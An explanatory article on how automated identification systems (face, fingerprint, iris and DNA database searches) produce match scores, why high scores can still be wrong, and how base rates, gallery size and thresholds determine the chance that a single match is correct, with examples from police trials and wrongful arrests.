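# When to trust an automated identification: single matches, match confidence and repeated confirmation

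## What does a system report when it says it has found a match?

Automated identification uses software to establish who or what a picture or sample shows by comparing it with stored records. Police forces search photographs of suspects against databases of mugshots, border agencies compare travellers with their passport photographs, zoologists recognise individual whales by the markings on their tails, and internet companies check uploaded files for copies of known illegal pictures. The software reports a match, or a list of possible matches, usually with a number beside each. The number measures how closely the picture or sample resembles the stored record. Many people read it as a degree of certainty, but a match with a very high number can still be wrong.

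Suppose a shop's camera films a man leaving with a coat he has not paid for. The police don't know his name, so they compare a still from the film (the *probe*) with their stored photographs of people they have arrested before (the *gallery*). The British government's factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) calls this "retrospective facial recognition", because the search is made after the event as part of an investigation. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, counted 252,798 such searches by police in 2024. Galleries can be huge. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida maintains one with about 15 million mugshots and 25 million driving-licence photographs, and 221 agencies have access to it, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, on the trade news site Biometric Update.

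### From a picture to a score

The software first finds the face in the photograph and crops the image to it. A neural network trained on very large numbers of photographs then turns the crop into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. Training adjusts the network until it produces nearly the same vector for two photographs of one person and widely separated vectors for photographs of different people. The individual numbers don't usually correspond to features a person could name, such as the width of a nose. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, tested face search programs from dozens of developers for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that runs the best-known trials of such products. The stored vectors ranged from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes, all in secret formats, and the testers saw no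 prospect of a common standard.

Next the software compares the probe's vector with a stored one. A common way to do so is to take the cosine of the angle between the two:

similarity(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (|a| × |b|)

where |a| is the length of the vector a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. With vectors of only two numbers, a probe at (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.96 against a record at (0.8, 0.6) and 0.60 against a record at (1, 0). Many makers rescale the result before anyone sees it.

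The software repeats the comparison across the gallery and sorts the results. In an example from Grother and colleagues, Pat scores 3.142, Bob 2.998, Ben 1.602 and Zeke 0.707. These numbers are *similarity scores*, and Pat, who has the highest, is the *rank-one candidate*. The list alone is not enough to work out how likely it is that the probe shows Pat. Bob's score is close to Pat's, and the probe may show neither of them.

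### What the operator gets to see

A phone that unlocks for its owner's face uses the same technology on an easier problem. It compares the face in front of it with one stored face and unlocks if the score is high enough. This is *verification*, in which the software makes one comparison to check a claimed identity. The search for the man with the coat is *identification*, in which there is no claim to check and the software searches a whole gallery. Every record in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to resemble him.

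Some identification systems display only the records that score above a *threshold*. Border watchlists work this way. Hardly any travellers are on the list, so the system should nearly always return nothing, and staff look at the screen only when an alert appears. Investigators of past crimes usually prefer a list of fixed length. They set the threshold to zero, ask for the best 20 or 50 candidates, and have an examiner review them.

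A system set to return a fixed number of candidates always returns that many. If the police have never photographed the man with the coat, the software still returns twenty people, one of them at rank one. Grother and colleagues note that such a system has a false alarm rate of 100% in searches for people who are not in the gallery. Merely having a rank-one candidate is therefore no evidence that the man is in the gallery. A low score doesn't rule anyone out either, because a poor picture of the right man also scores low.

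### The two errors, and the trade between them

A search is *mated* if the person sought is in the gallery and *non-mated* if he is not. The police in the shop case do not know which of these they are running. Testers do know, because they build the gallery themselves, and so they can measure how often a system goes wrong in each situation:

- The *false negative identification rate* is the share of mated searches that fail to return the right record above the threshold. (Where an examiner will look at only the top few candidates, a right record further down the list also counts as a miss.)
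- The *false positive identification rate* is the share of non-mated searches that return at least one record above the threshold.
- The *false match rate* concerns single comparisons: it is the share of comparisons between two different people that score above the threshold.

If a search consists of N independent comparisons, the last two are connected by simple arithmetic:

false positive identification rate = 1 − (1 − false match rate)ᴺ

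When the false positive identification rate is small, it is close to the false match rate multiplied by N, the number of people in the gallery. Grother and colleagues give an example with a gallery of 12 million people. To limit false positives to one in 400 non-mated searches, the software can confuse two strangers only about once in five billion comparisons. A maker can therefore make a product look millions of times better by quoting the false match rate instead of the false positive identification rate, even though both figures are accurate.

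Ten invented searches illustrate the threshold's effect. In five of them, the right person is in the gallery and their record ranks first, with a score of 0.95, 0.88, 0.81, 0.72 or 0.58. In the other five, the person is absent, and the most similar stranger scores 0.76, 0.66, 0.55, 0.47 or 0.40.

| Threshold | Mated searches that miss the right record | Non-mated searches that return a stranger |
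|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.90 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold brings both columns to zero, because the stranger at 0.76 outscores two of the people whom the software ought to find.

Real systems make far fewer errors than this toy example, but they face the same trade-off. In the 2021 tests, with good portraits and 12 million people enrolled, the best programs failed to rank the right person first in only about 0.1% of mated searches. When Grother and colleagues raised the threshold until just one non-mated search in a thousand gave a false positive, the two best programs missed between 3 and 5% of the people they should have found, and the other leading programs missed more than 8%. The right record was often still at the top of the list, but its score was below the threshold. In an earlier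 edition of the tests (NIST, 2019), 5% or more of images had this problem, and their true and false matches had indistinguishable scores. The programs have improved since. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a large French supplier, claims to have cut its errors on border photographs by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. Such progress gives users better pairs of error rates to choose from, but they still have to trade missed matches against false ones.

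Operators often choose the threshold mainly for reasons other than how sure they want to be of a match. Grother and colleagues imagine a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to check ten alerts an hour. To keep within that limit, it would set the threshold so that 2.4% of non-mated searches raise an alert. Some British police forces use a threshold of 0.6 for live facial recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a watchlist. The National Physical Laboratory recommends 0.64, so a face that scores 0.62 counts as a match for those forces but would not at the recommended setting. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* points out that police may go below the recommended threshold without asking a judge.

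### The same steps outside face recognition

Fingerprint programs have long compared the points where ridges end or fork, and some now produce vectors, as face programs do. One product in NIST's *PFT III Evaluation Report Card* (2026) consists of a "Fingerprint Embedding Extractor" and a "Cosine Similarity Comparator". Software for wildlife research compares an animal's spots, stripes or fin notches with those of known animals in a catalogue, and it too has to allow for an animal that is not in the catalogue.

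A number-plate reader extracts the characters from a picture and looks for them in a list of wanted plates, sometimes allowing for a misread letter. Its confidence figure usually applies to how well it read the characters, so a perfect reading can still lead to the wrong car if the list is out of date. To search for a known image file, software computes a perceptual hash, a short string of bits that changes little when someone shrinks or recompresses the picture, and counts the bits that differ between two hashes. A low count means a close match, as a low score usually does with iris scans. Systems in all these fields have a probe, a gallery, a measure of likeness and a rule for what to report.

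### What "93 percent" measures

Each maker chooses the scale of its own scores. Fingerprint tests by NIST show how much these scales differ, because NIST gives different products the same task and publishes their thresholds. The products search pairs of index fingers against a database of 1.6 million people, with a false positive allowed in one of every thousand searches for people who aren't in the database. NIST's *Friction Ridge Image and Features (FRIF) Technology Evaluation (TE)* (2025) lists a threshold of 2,422,541 for a program from the Slovak company Innovatrics. NIST's *FRIFTE E1N Report Card* (2026) lists 806 for a program from the Japanese company NEC. A later Innovatrics entry had a threshold of 0.916.

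That last change was a change of units, which by itself makes a program no better or worse. Biometric Update's *Thales makes strong debut in NIST’s FRIF fingerprint biometrics benchmark* wrongly presented it as a great improvement because scores above two million had been "impractically high". With its threshold set that high, the older program missed only 0.05% of the people it should have found, so it must have routinely given genuine pairs scores in the millions.

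The same score can mean different things even within one product. NIST found that, for the same false positive rate, NEC's program needed a threshold of 435 in one ten-finger test and 1,670 in another. Face recognition scores look easier to interpret but have the same problem. In *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology*, Knott, Serna and colleagues (2025) collected scores from five commercial services, including Amazon's. Each service returned a "confidence score", but the distributions differed so much that the researchers had to rescale the scores before combining them.

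Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes the arrest of Robert Dillon after software returned a "93 percent similarity score". The score means that the software rated two pictures as very alike on a scale that looks like a percentage. Estimating the probability that the match is correct requires further data on how often matches with such scores prove right. Without those data, people can easily mistake the score for that probability.

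A match score applies to one pair of pictures, whereas a system's accuracy is an average over many searches whose answers the testers know. People often confuse the two. Biometric Update reports that software identified another arrested man, Jalil Richardson, "at 85 percent accuracy", and even POST calls the British setting of 0.6 an "accuracy threshold". The Florida system that produced Dillon's score runs algorithms from Idemia, and IDEMIA Public Security says that it came first in most of NIST's latest face search tests. Even if that is true, those tests used large sets of mugshots and border photographs, and their results don't show how reliable one match from a grainy surveillance picture is.

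The 93 percent score is also not the chance that this match is right. In a lawsuit over an arrest at a casino in Reno, Nevada, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project told the court that a score represents apparent similarity, not the probability of identification. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* disputes other parts of their brief but accepts this point. A former guard at the casino swore that he had received up to a dozen false alerts a day with similarity scores of 100 percent. He estimated that about half of all alerts were false, while the casino's security director estimated about a tenth, and no outside test settles which figure is right. But if even one of those alerts happened as the guard described, a wrong match can score 100 percent.

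A low error rate across all scans does not show how likely a particular match is to be correct. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a trial in 2026 and reported eight incorrect alerts, or 0.0009% of scans. But Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that the trial produced only 209 alerts, so nearly 4% of the alerts were wrong. An officer who receives an alert needs that larger figure. The campaign group Big Brother Watch, summarising a report by the police inspectorate, says that some British officers have treated the scores as entirely accurate and made no further inquiries.

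A reported match does not give the chance that the person did what the police suspect. The man in the shop's film may have paid for the coat at another till, and a perfect identification would not reveal that. In Jacksonville, Florida, a dating-app user sent two photographs to an undercover policeman posing as a 13-year-old girl. Officers ran a search on the photographs and arrested the man it returned. According to Biometric Update, the photographs did show him, but a sex offender had copied them from his Facebook page.

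## How likely is a single match to be correct?

The probability that a single match is correct depends on the software's two error rates and on how often the person sought is in the gallery, a figure that no software maker can supply. Bayes' rule, a theorem about how new evidence should change a probability, combines the three.

Suppose the police run 10,000 searches like the one for the man with the coat, and 30% of the people in the pictures have a record in the gallery. That makes 3,000 mated searches and 7,000 non-mated ones. If the software finds the right person in 95% of the mated searches, it produces 2,850 correct matches. If it returns a stranger in 1% of the non-mated searches, it also produces 70 wrong ones. About 98% of the matches are then correct.

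Now suppose that only 1% of the people in the pictures have a record, but the software and its threshold stay the same. Then 10,000 searches give 95 correct matches and 99 wrong ones, so a match is correct about 49% of the time.

Statisticians usually write the rule in terms of odds:

odds that a match is right = (share enrolled ÷ share not enrolled) × (hit rate ÷ false positive identification rate)

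The formula repeats the counting above. Correct matches are proportional to the share of enrolled people times the hit rate, wrong ones to the share of absent people times the false positive identification rate, and dividing one by the other gives the odds. The first bracket is the *prior odds*, which come from the base rate. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, here 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. With 30% enrolled, the odds are 3/7 × 95, or about 41 to 1. With 1% enrolled they are 1/99 × 95, or a little under 1 to 1. (Odds of x to 1 are a probability of x ÷ (x + 1).)

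The rule also gives the probability that the rank-one candidate is correct in a search without a threshold. Even if the software ranks the right person first in 99.9% of mated searches, the likelihood ratio is only 0.999 ÷ 1, because every non-mated search also returns a candidate. If 30% of the people sought are in the gallery, the rank-one candidate is correct about 30% of the time.

### What a large gallery does to a small error rate

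If f is the false match rate, one comparison with a stranger stays below the threshold with probability 1 − f. All N independent comparisons stay below it with probability (1 − f)ᴺ, so at least one stranger is falsely matched with probability 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ, which is the gallery-size formula given earlier.

With a gallery of one million and a false match rate of one in a million, a non-mated search returns one false match on average. About 37% of these searches return none, another 37% return one, and the rest return two or more, so the false positive identification rate is about 63%. At a false match rate of one in 100 million, the false positive identification rate falls to about 1%, the figure used above.

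| False match rate | Non-mated searches that return a stranger | Matches that are right, 30% enrolled | Matches that are right, 1% enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | 1% | 98% | 49% |
| 1 in 1 million | 63% | 39% | 1.5% |

Both rows use a hit rate of 95%, although a looser threshold would in practice find a few more of the right people. The table also leaves out strangers returned in mated searches, which makes the software look more accurate than it is at the looser setting. At that setting, a search for a man who is in the gallery will also return about one stranger on average. Over the 10,000 searches with 30% enrolled, that gives about 10,000 strangers' records and 2,850 right ones, so an officer who picks one reported record at random will be right only about 22% of the time. At the stricter setting, including these strangers lowers the figure only from 98% to 97%.

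The assumption of independence matters more. Some faces resemble many others, for reasons covered in the next section, so false matches cluster on certain people. If 1% of the population falsely match one record in 10,000 and everybody else never falsely matches, the average false match rate is still one in a million. But in a gallery of a million, the unlucky 1% are nearly certain to match someone and the other 99% never do, so the false positive identification rate is 1%. The formula predicts 63% for everyone, which is far too high on average but too low for the unlucky 1%.

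NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives a milder example, in which the gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 for comparisons between two different women, one in 10 million between two different men, and zero between a woman and a man. A woman who is not in the gallery therefore has about an 18% chance of matching somebody in it, and a man who is not in it has a 0.8% chance, even though four-fifths of the records are men's. If the operator searches for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, nearly all the false positives will be women.

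Some programs arrange the gallery into an index or graph and examine only part of it, or adjust each score based on the other scores in the search, instead of making N separate comparisons. NIST warns that the formula is wrong for such programs, and notes that the false positive identification rate of some of them hardly rises as the gallery grows. It is better for an operator to measure that rate directly, by searching the real gallery for people known to be absent from it, than to calculate it from the developer's false match rate.

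### Tightening the threshold as the gallery grows

Searching more records produces more false matches, which a stricter threshold can reduce. John Daugman, the Cambridge computer scientist who devised the first widely used method of iris recognition, worked out how much stricter the threshold has to be. His method converts an image of the iris into a 2,048-bit code and measures the share of bits that differ between two codes, so a low share means a close match. Codes from two pictures of the same eye differ in a fairly small share of their bits, while codes from different eyes differ in about half, much as two series of coin tosses would.

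The coin-tossing is what makes large searches possible. Neighbouring bits tend to agree, so a code behaves like roughly 250 independent tosses instead of 2,048, but even with 250 tosses a result far from half is extremely rare, and the chance drops steeply with distance. Daugman (2006), in *Probing the Uniqueness and Randomness of IrisCodes*, used some 200 billion comparisons between different eyes to measure that drop, and proposed this rule:

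largest difference to accept = 0.32 − 0.012 × log₁₀ N

When the system compares a code with a single record, it can accept a match if up to 32% of the bits differ. The limit falls to 28.4% for a gallery of a thousand records and 24.8% for a million. Each tenfold increase in the gallery lowers the limit by 1.2 percentage points, which makes a false match in any one comparison about ten times rarer. The false positive identification rate, which is roughly the gallery size N times the false match rate f, therefore stays about the same.

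The numbers 0.32 and 0.012 apply to Daugman's codes, and another program needs its own numbers. He has also warned that some newer neural-network methods produce more strongly correlated scores for twins, and for one person's left and right eyes, than his method does.

Tightening has a price, since a blurred picture of the right eye may differ from the stored code by 26%. NIST (2026) measured that price for one iris program with 500,000 people enrolled:

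| What the system compares | People missed when 1% of non-mated searches give a false positive | People missed when 0.1% do |
|---|---|---|
| Both eyes | 0.51% | 0.61% |
| One eye | 1.2% | 11.3% |

Cutting the false positive rate to a tenth adds almost no missed matches when the program uses both eyes, but with one eye it makes the program miss more than one enrolled person in ten. The likelihood ratio of a match rises from around 100 to around 990 with two eyes and 890 with one. A match from the strict one-eye system is therefore almost as trustworthy as one from the two-eye system, but a failure to match is much weaker evidence that the person isn't enrolled.

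### Face recognition test results

Bayes' rule needs both error rates at the same threshold. The 2021 tests by Grother and colleagues provide both for a gallery of 12 million people. The two best programs missed 3 to 5% of enrolled people at a false positive identification rate of one in a thousand. IDEMIA Public Security claims first place in NIST's 2026 face search tests, which it says included a gallery of the same size, but a ranking doesn't provide the error rates needed for the calculation.

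Those rates give a likelihood ratio of at least 950. If 30% of the people searched for are in the gallery, a match is correct 99.8% of the time. That falls to about 91% if 1% of them are in the gallery, and to about 9% if only one in 10,000 is. The best current programs should do better on similarly good portraits.

The false positive rate also depends on the person's demographic group. For a 2025 report on demographic differences, NIST searched border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions of the world. It set each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for Eastern European women who were not in the gallery gave a false positive. With one program, the rate for East Asian women was about 200 times higher, which would be about 40% of searches. With another, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. The difference comes partly from the programs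 and partly from the gallery, which held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women.

Suppose the program with the 200-fold difference finds 95% of enrolled people in both groups, and 30% of the women searched for in each group are in the gallery. A match is then right 99.5% of the time for the Eastern European women and about 50% of the time for the East Asian women, but the officer sees the same screen in both cases. NIST advises setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives.

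### The base rate belongs to the situation

The share of people checked who are in the gallery varies far more between uses than the error rates of good programs do. When an airline checks faces at a boarding gate, nearly everybody in the queue is on the passenger list. If 999 people in 1,000 are on it, and the system finds 98% of them and returns a false match for 1% of the rest, only about one match in 100,000 is wrong. A football stadium may look for a few banned supporters among tens of thousands of visitors. If one visitor in 10,000 is on its list, the same system gives about a hundred false alerts for each correct one.

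Police seldom know the base rate for searches of old photographs. They can estimate it from past cases in which they later learned who the person was, but those may be the easier cases, with better pictures and known offenders. The estimate also depends on which cases they count. Shoplifters in general may often have a police record, while people who steal once from an expensive coat shop may not. If the police can't settle on one figure, they can put a high and a low one into the rule and see whether the answer changes.

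A street camera is easier to assess because officers can stop the person it matches and find out who they are. One example is the trial in Western Australia, whose early figures appear above. Police mounted cameras on or near marked vans and used NEC's NeoFace M40 program to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, registered sex offenders, missing people and others. The list held around 4,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *Western Australia’s LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*.

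RTRFM's *WA Facial Recognition Trial Raises Ethical Questions* (2026) put the number of arrests at 79 by the start of October 2026. The trial ended on 31 October, and Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives the final count, shown here beside the early one:

| | Early October | End of trial |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | about 905,000 | 1,380,882 |
| Alerts | 209 | 292 |
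| Wrong alerts | 8 | 9 |
| Wrong alerts as a share of faces | 0.0009% | 0.00065% |
| Wrong alerts as a share of alerts | 3.8% | 3.1% |

The police publish the share of scanned faces that were wrongly matched and present it as a sign of high accuracy. A passer-by can use that figure to judge how likely the cameras are to pick him out by mistake. An officer looking at an alert needs the share of alerts that were wrong, which was 3.1%, nearly 5,000 times larger. Because this is based on only nine errors, the long-run share could plausibly be between about 1.4% and 5.8%.

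Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* calls the 0.00065% a false match rate, but it is very nearly the false positive identification rate, because almost every face scanned belonged to someone not on the list. If the program compared each face with all 4,000 records, it made about 5.5 billion comparisons and nine errors, a false match rate of roughly one in 600 million. If the formula holds for this program, about one passer-by in 600 would set off a false alert with a list of a million people at the same threshold.

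The 97% of alerts that were right also reflects how many people on the list passed the cameras. There was about one correct alert for every 4,900 faces. If people on the list had been ten times rarer, there would have been about 28 correct alerts and the same nine wrong ones, so only three-quarters of the alerts would have been right. Accuracy was probably lower than 97% at the Perth Royal Show, an annual fair where the cameras scanned 223,749 faces during the trial and raised just 15 alerts. At the trial's overall rate of wrong alerts per face scanned, one or two of those 15 would have been wrong, or about 10%. The police have not said how many were.

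The published figures don't include the number of people on the list who walked past without an alert. The same 292 alerts could have come from cameras that caught nearly all of the listed people who passed or fewer than half. This doesn't affect the 3.1%, which is calculated from the alerts alone. But the figures don't show how well the system finds wanted people, or whether the police kept errors low by setting a threshold that misses many of them. The police describe their threshold as "conservative". To measure the misses, they would have to put volunteers on the list and send them past the cameras. Western Australia Police Force promised in its *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) to review "detection accuracy" as well as false positives, and says that an internal evaluation will now follow.

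The error count also comes from the police. According to UA.News' *Western Australia Police scanned 1.38 million faces in trial*, the police commissioner said that officers spoke with everyone the system wrongly picked out and arrested none of them. The same article quotes Bill Rowlings of Civil Liberties Australia, who objects to how the police calculated the error rate and wants to know how many of the 122 arrests end in convictions. That figure would be worth knowing, but it concerns whether the people arrested were guilty, not whether the cameras identified them correctly.

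### Does searching a database weaken a DNA match?

Statisticians have argued since the 1990s over how searching a large database affects the strength of a DNA match as evidence. Suppose the police have no suspect, and they compare a stain from a crime scene with the DNA profiles of a million people in a database. Exactly one man matches, and an unrelated person would have a 1 in 10 million chance of matching. Statisticians disagreed about whether this match is weaker evidence against him than it would have been if the police had already suspected him and tested nobody else.

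The US National Research Council (1996), in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence*, considered a match found by searching a database to be weaker evidence. It recommended multiplying the chance of a coincidental match by the number of profiles searched, which is the same as the gallery-size formula. With a million profiles, a chance of one in 10 million becomes one in ten. If all million people are innocent, a search will still match at least one of them about 10% of the time.

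Anders Stockmarr (1999), in *Likelihood Ratios for Evaluating DNA Evidence When the Suspect Is Found Through a Database Search*, supported the Council with a different argument. He pointed out that nobody has this man in mind before the search. The hypotheses one can state in advance are that the source of the stain is in the database and that he isn't. A single match is ten times as probable if the source is in the database as if he isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 10.

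David Balding and Peter Donnelly (1996) reached the opposite conclusion in *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database Search*. They compared the hypothesis that this man left the stain with the hypothesis that someone else did. The search also cleared 999,999 other people, any of whom might have been the source, so the case against him is slightly stronger than if the police had tested him alone. In the extreme case, where the database held everyone in the world and only one person matched, he would have to be the source (barring laboratory error), yet the Council's rule would discount that match more than any other.

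The two sides agree on how likely the man is to be the source, although their figures seem to be millions apart. Suppose that five million people, including everyone in the database, could have left the stain, and that before the search each was equally likely to be the source.

| | Stockmarr | Balding and Donnelly |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The source is in the database | This man is the source |
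| Prior odds | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4,999,999 |
| Likelihood ratio | 10 | 12.5 million |
| Odds after the search | 2.5 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |

Both calculations give a probability of 71%. They have to agree because, once only one person in the database matches, "the source is in the database" and "this man is the source" mean the same thing. If the police had picked this man at random and tested only him, the likelihood ratio would have been 10 million and the odds 2 to 1, or 67%. Balding and Donnelly are therefore right that the search strengthens the case against him a little. The Council's one in ten is also correct, but it measures how often such a search would accuse somebody if the source were not in the database. It is not the probability that this man is innocent, which is 29% in the example.

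Stockmarr objected that Balding and Donnelly let the data choose their hypothesis, since they name the man only after the search has found him. The objection is strong when a statistician tests many hypotheses and reports the one that succeeds. It is much weaker under Bayes' rule, because every possible source, including this man, has a prior probability before the search, even if nobody had thought of him.

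The danger is that someone combines the likelihood ratio from one column with the prior odds from the other. A juror who hears "12.5 million" and assumes the man was a likely suspect before the match will be far too confident, while one who hears "ten" and applies it to a man picked from five million will hardly suspect him.

The case against a suspect found through a database is usually weaker overall, as many people feel, because police who test a suspect they already have generally have other reasons to suspect him. If those reasons gave him a one in 100 chance of being the source, the DNA match would raise the odds that he is the source to about 100,000 to 1. For the man from the database, who has only the match against him, the odds are 2.5 to 1.

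The calculation for the man with the coat used Stockmarr's form, with prior odds that the thief was somewhere in the gallery. Balding and Donnelly's form would give the same answer for a search that returns one record. But the extra strength of evidence that they found would be smaller for a face search, because it depends on the search ruling out everybody else. DNA typing rarely fails to match a person to his own good-quality sample, whereas a face search that misses 5% of the people it should find leaves each of the others in the gallery with a small chance of being the thief.

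## Why can a wrong match come with high confidence?

A wrong match with a high score often comes from a search that worked as designed. The software looks for the record most like the submitted picture. If the right record is missing, or if the picture is poor or doctored, the most similar record may well belong to someone else.

### A program that has to choose

A ranking always has a top entry, even when the person sought is not in the gallery. Classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, have the same problem, but it is harder to notice because they report probabilities that add up to 100%.

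Suppose marine biologists train a neural network to recognise three whales, Alba, Bruno and Cleo. For each photograph the network calculates one raw score per whale, known as a logit, and a function called *softmax* converts the logits into probabilities:

probability of whale i = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

where zᵢ is the logit for whale i. The biologists then photograph a fourth whale, and the network gives it logits of 4, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the network reports Alba with 93.6%, Bruno with 4.7% and Cleo with 1.7%. It has no way to report "none of them". At best, the 93.6% is the probability that this is Alba on the assumption that it is one of the three.

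Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, because only the differences between them affect the result. A clear picture of Alba with logits of 14, 11 and 10 therefore gets 93.6% too. The fourth whale's logits are much lower, which suggests that it resembles none of the three, but the biologists see only the percentage.

Face search programs mostly avoid this version of the problem. Developers often train them with softmax, then remove that last step and compare vectors instead, so every record in the gallery can have a low score at once. The program still ranks someone first, and that choice can be close to arbitrary. In *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026) searched for men who were not in the gallery, using ten copies of one network that differed only in their random starting values. For each good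 photograph, the ten copies ranked an average of about four different strangers first.

In *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013), Walter Scheirer and colleagues described the general problem of recognising known classes when some inputs belong to none of them. An ordinary classifier assigns every possible picture to one of its classes, even pictures unlike any in its training data. They proposed penalising classifiers that extend a class far beyond the training examples.

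Abhijit Bendale and Terrance Boult (2016) applied the idea to neural networks in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*. Their method, OpenMax, stores the average logits for each whale's training pictures and estimates how far from that average a genuine picture of the whale could plausibly be. If a new picture is too far from Alba's average, OpenMax moves part of Alba's logit to an extra class called "unknown". Suppose the picture of the fourth whale gives Alba a logit of 4, and OpenMax moves nine-tenths of it. Alba's logit is then 0.4 and that of "unknown" is 3.6, so softmax gives about 88% to "unknown" and less than 4% to Alba.

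Such methods help, but someone still has to set the cut-off distance. Pangelinan and colleagues point out that the right cut-off depends on picture quality and the make-up of the gallery. Some later methods train the network on examples of unknowns, but the unknowns that cause trouble in use are the ones nobody thought to include. A fourth whale whose tail looks almost exactly like Alba's will still be accepted as Alba, because its picture lies close to Alba's average. The larger the gallery, the more likely it is to contain such a look-alike.

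### The best of a million strangers

Suppose a program's scores for pairs of strangers average 0.20 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10. A score of 0.60 is extremely unusual for any one pair, but a search reports the highest of many scores. With the same probe and program, the highest score is typically about 0.45 for a gallery of 100 strangers, 0.58 for 10,000 and 0.68 for a million. Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, but the best wrong score still rises with the size of the gallery, until it is as high as the score a mediocre picture of the right person would get.

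When facial recognition software wrongly ranks a stranger as the top match, he looks like the person sought because the software selected him for that resemblance. In its lawsuit over the arrest of Robert Dillon, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a falsely matched candidate "will, by algorithmic design, resemble the actual perpetrator", according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The resemblance can then mislead a witness who sees the stranger's photograph in a line-up.

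The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the program that British police use to search the Police National Database, which holds records from forces across the UK. Testers used photographs of 401 volunteers to search a gallery of about 180,000 police custody photographs. In 3,914 searches, they left out the volunteer's own record, so any match was wrong. The highest-scoring record scored above 0.70 in 32.6% of those searches, above 0.80 in 2.7% and above 0.85 in 0.2%.

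In another 3,513 searches the right record was in the gallery, and it scored above 0.85 in 97.4% of them. So with good pictures, the program's scores separated most strangers from most correct matches. But the volunteers included a pair of identical twins, whose pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of one person usually do. The program never confused them, because each twin's own record scored even higher. The testers left comparisons between the twins out of the false positive figures. If the police had only one twin on file, though, a search for the other could return the wrong twin with a score as high as a correct match usually gets.

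### Unfamiliar and blurred pictures

A classifier can become more confident as its input becomes less like anything in its training data. Matthias Hein, Maksym Andriushchenko and Julian Bitterwolf (2019) proved this for a common type of network in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data*. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit (the raw score for a class) changes linearly with the input. An input that keeps moving away from the training data in one direction eventually enters a region it never leaves. There, one logit nearly always grows faster than the others, so the gap between them keeps widening and the network's confidence keeps rising.

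Suppose the logits at distance t into that last region are 2 + 0.5t for Alba and 3 + 0.3t for Bruno. If these are the only two classes, softmax gives Alba 27% at t = 0, 73% at t = 10 and 99.99% at t = 50. The confidence rises because the network is extending a trend from its training data into a region where it has no data, not because the picture has become more like Alba.

The brightness of a real photograph is limited, so a photograph can't be infinitely far from the training data. The proof also doesn't show how often real photographs cause the problem, and it applies to classifiers that use softmax. If a face search program instead scores matches by the cosine between two vectors, the score can't exceed 1, however strange the probe image is.

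In 2026 tests by Pangelinan and colleagues, by contrast, blur alone made a face recognition program miss people without making it produce confident wrong matches. The tests used police photographs of 12,926 Black men, with the stored pictures kept sharp and the probes (the pictures submitted for searching) degraded. In the worst condition, the researchers shrank each probe to 14 by 14 pixels and enlarged it again, which left about five pixels between the eyes. They used a match threshold that worked well for sharp probes. As quality fell, the share of enrolled men whose search cleared that threshold dropped below 2%, while the program still rejected nearly all the men who were not enrolled.

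Wrong matches become a danger when an operator lowers the threshold to get results from bad pictures. The researchers also gave the program the best possible threshold for each level of picture quality, which no police force could know in advance. When severely degraded pictures of enrolled men cleared this lower threshold, the top record was the right man in only 66 to 84% of cases. Pangelinan and colleagues also cite earlier tests with poor search pictures, poor stored pictures or both, in which leading programs returned a stranger in more than 20% of searches for people who weren't enrolled. Blur probably causes these errors by removing the details that distinguish two faces.

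Police run face recognition searches on poor-quality pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes the arrest of Christopher Gatlin, who spent 17 months in jail after a program returned him as a possible match for a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

### Higher scores for strangers in some groups

In the test of the Police National Database program, a stranger's photograph was far more likely to score high when the search was for a Black woman than for a white man. The gallery contained about 30,000 photographs from each of six groups (Asian, Black and white women and men), so its makeup doesn't explain the difference. The pictures were also good, with around 200 pixels between the eyes. In 28 difficult cases, the testers could mark the eyes by hand and search again.

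| Threshold | Enrolled people found | False positives, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
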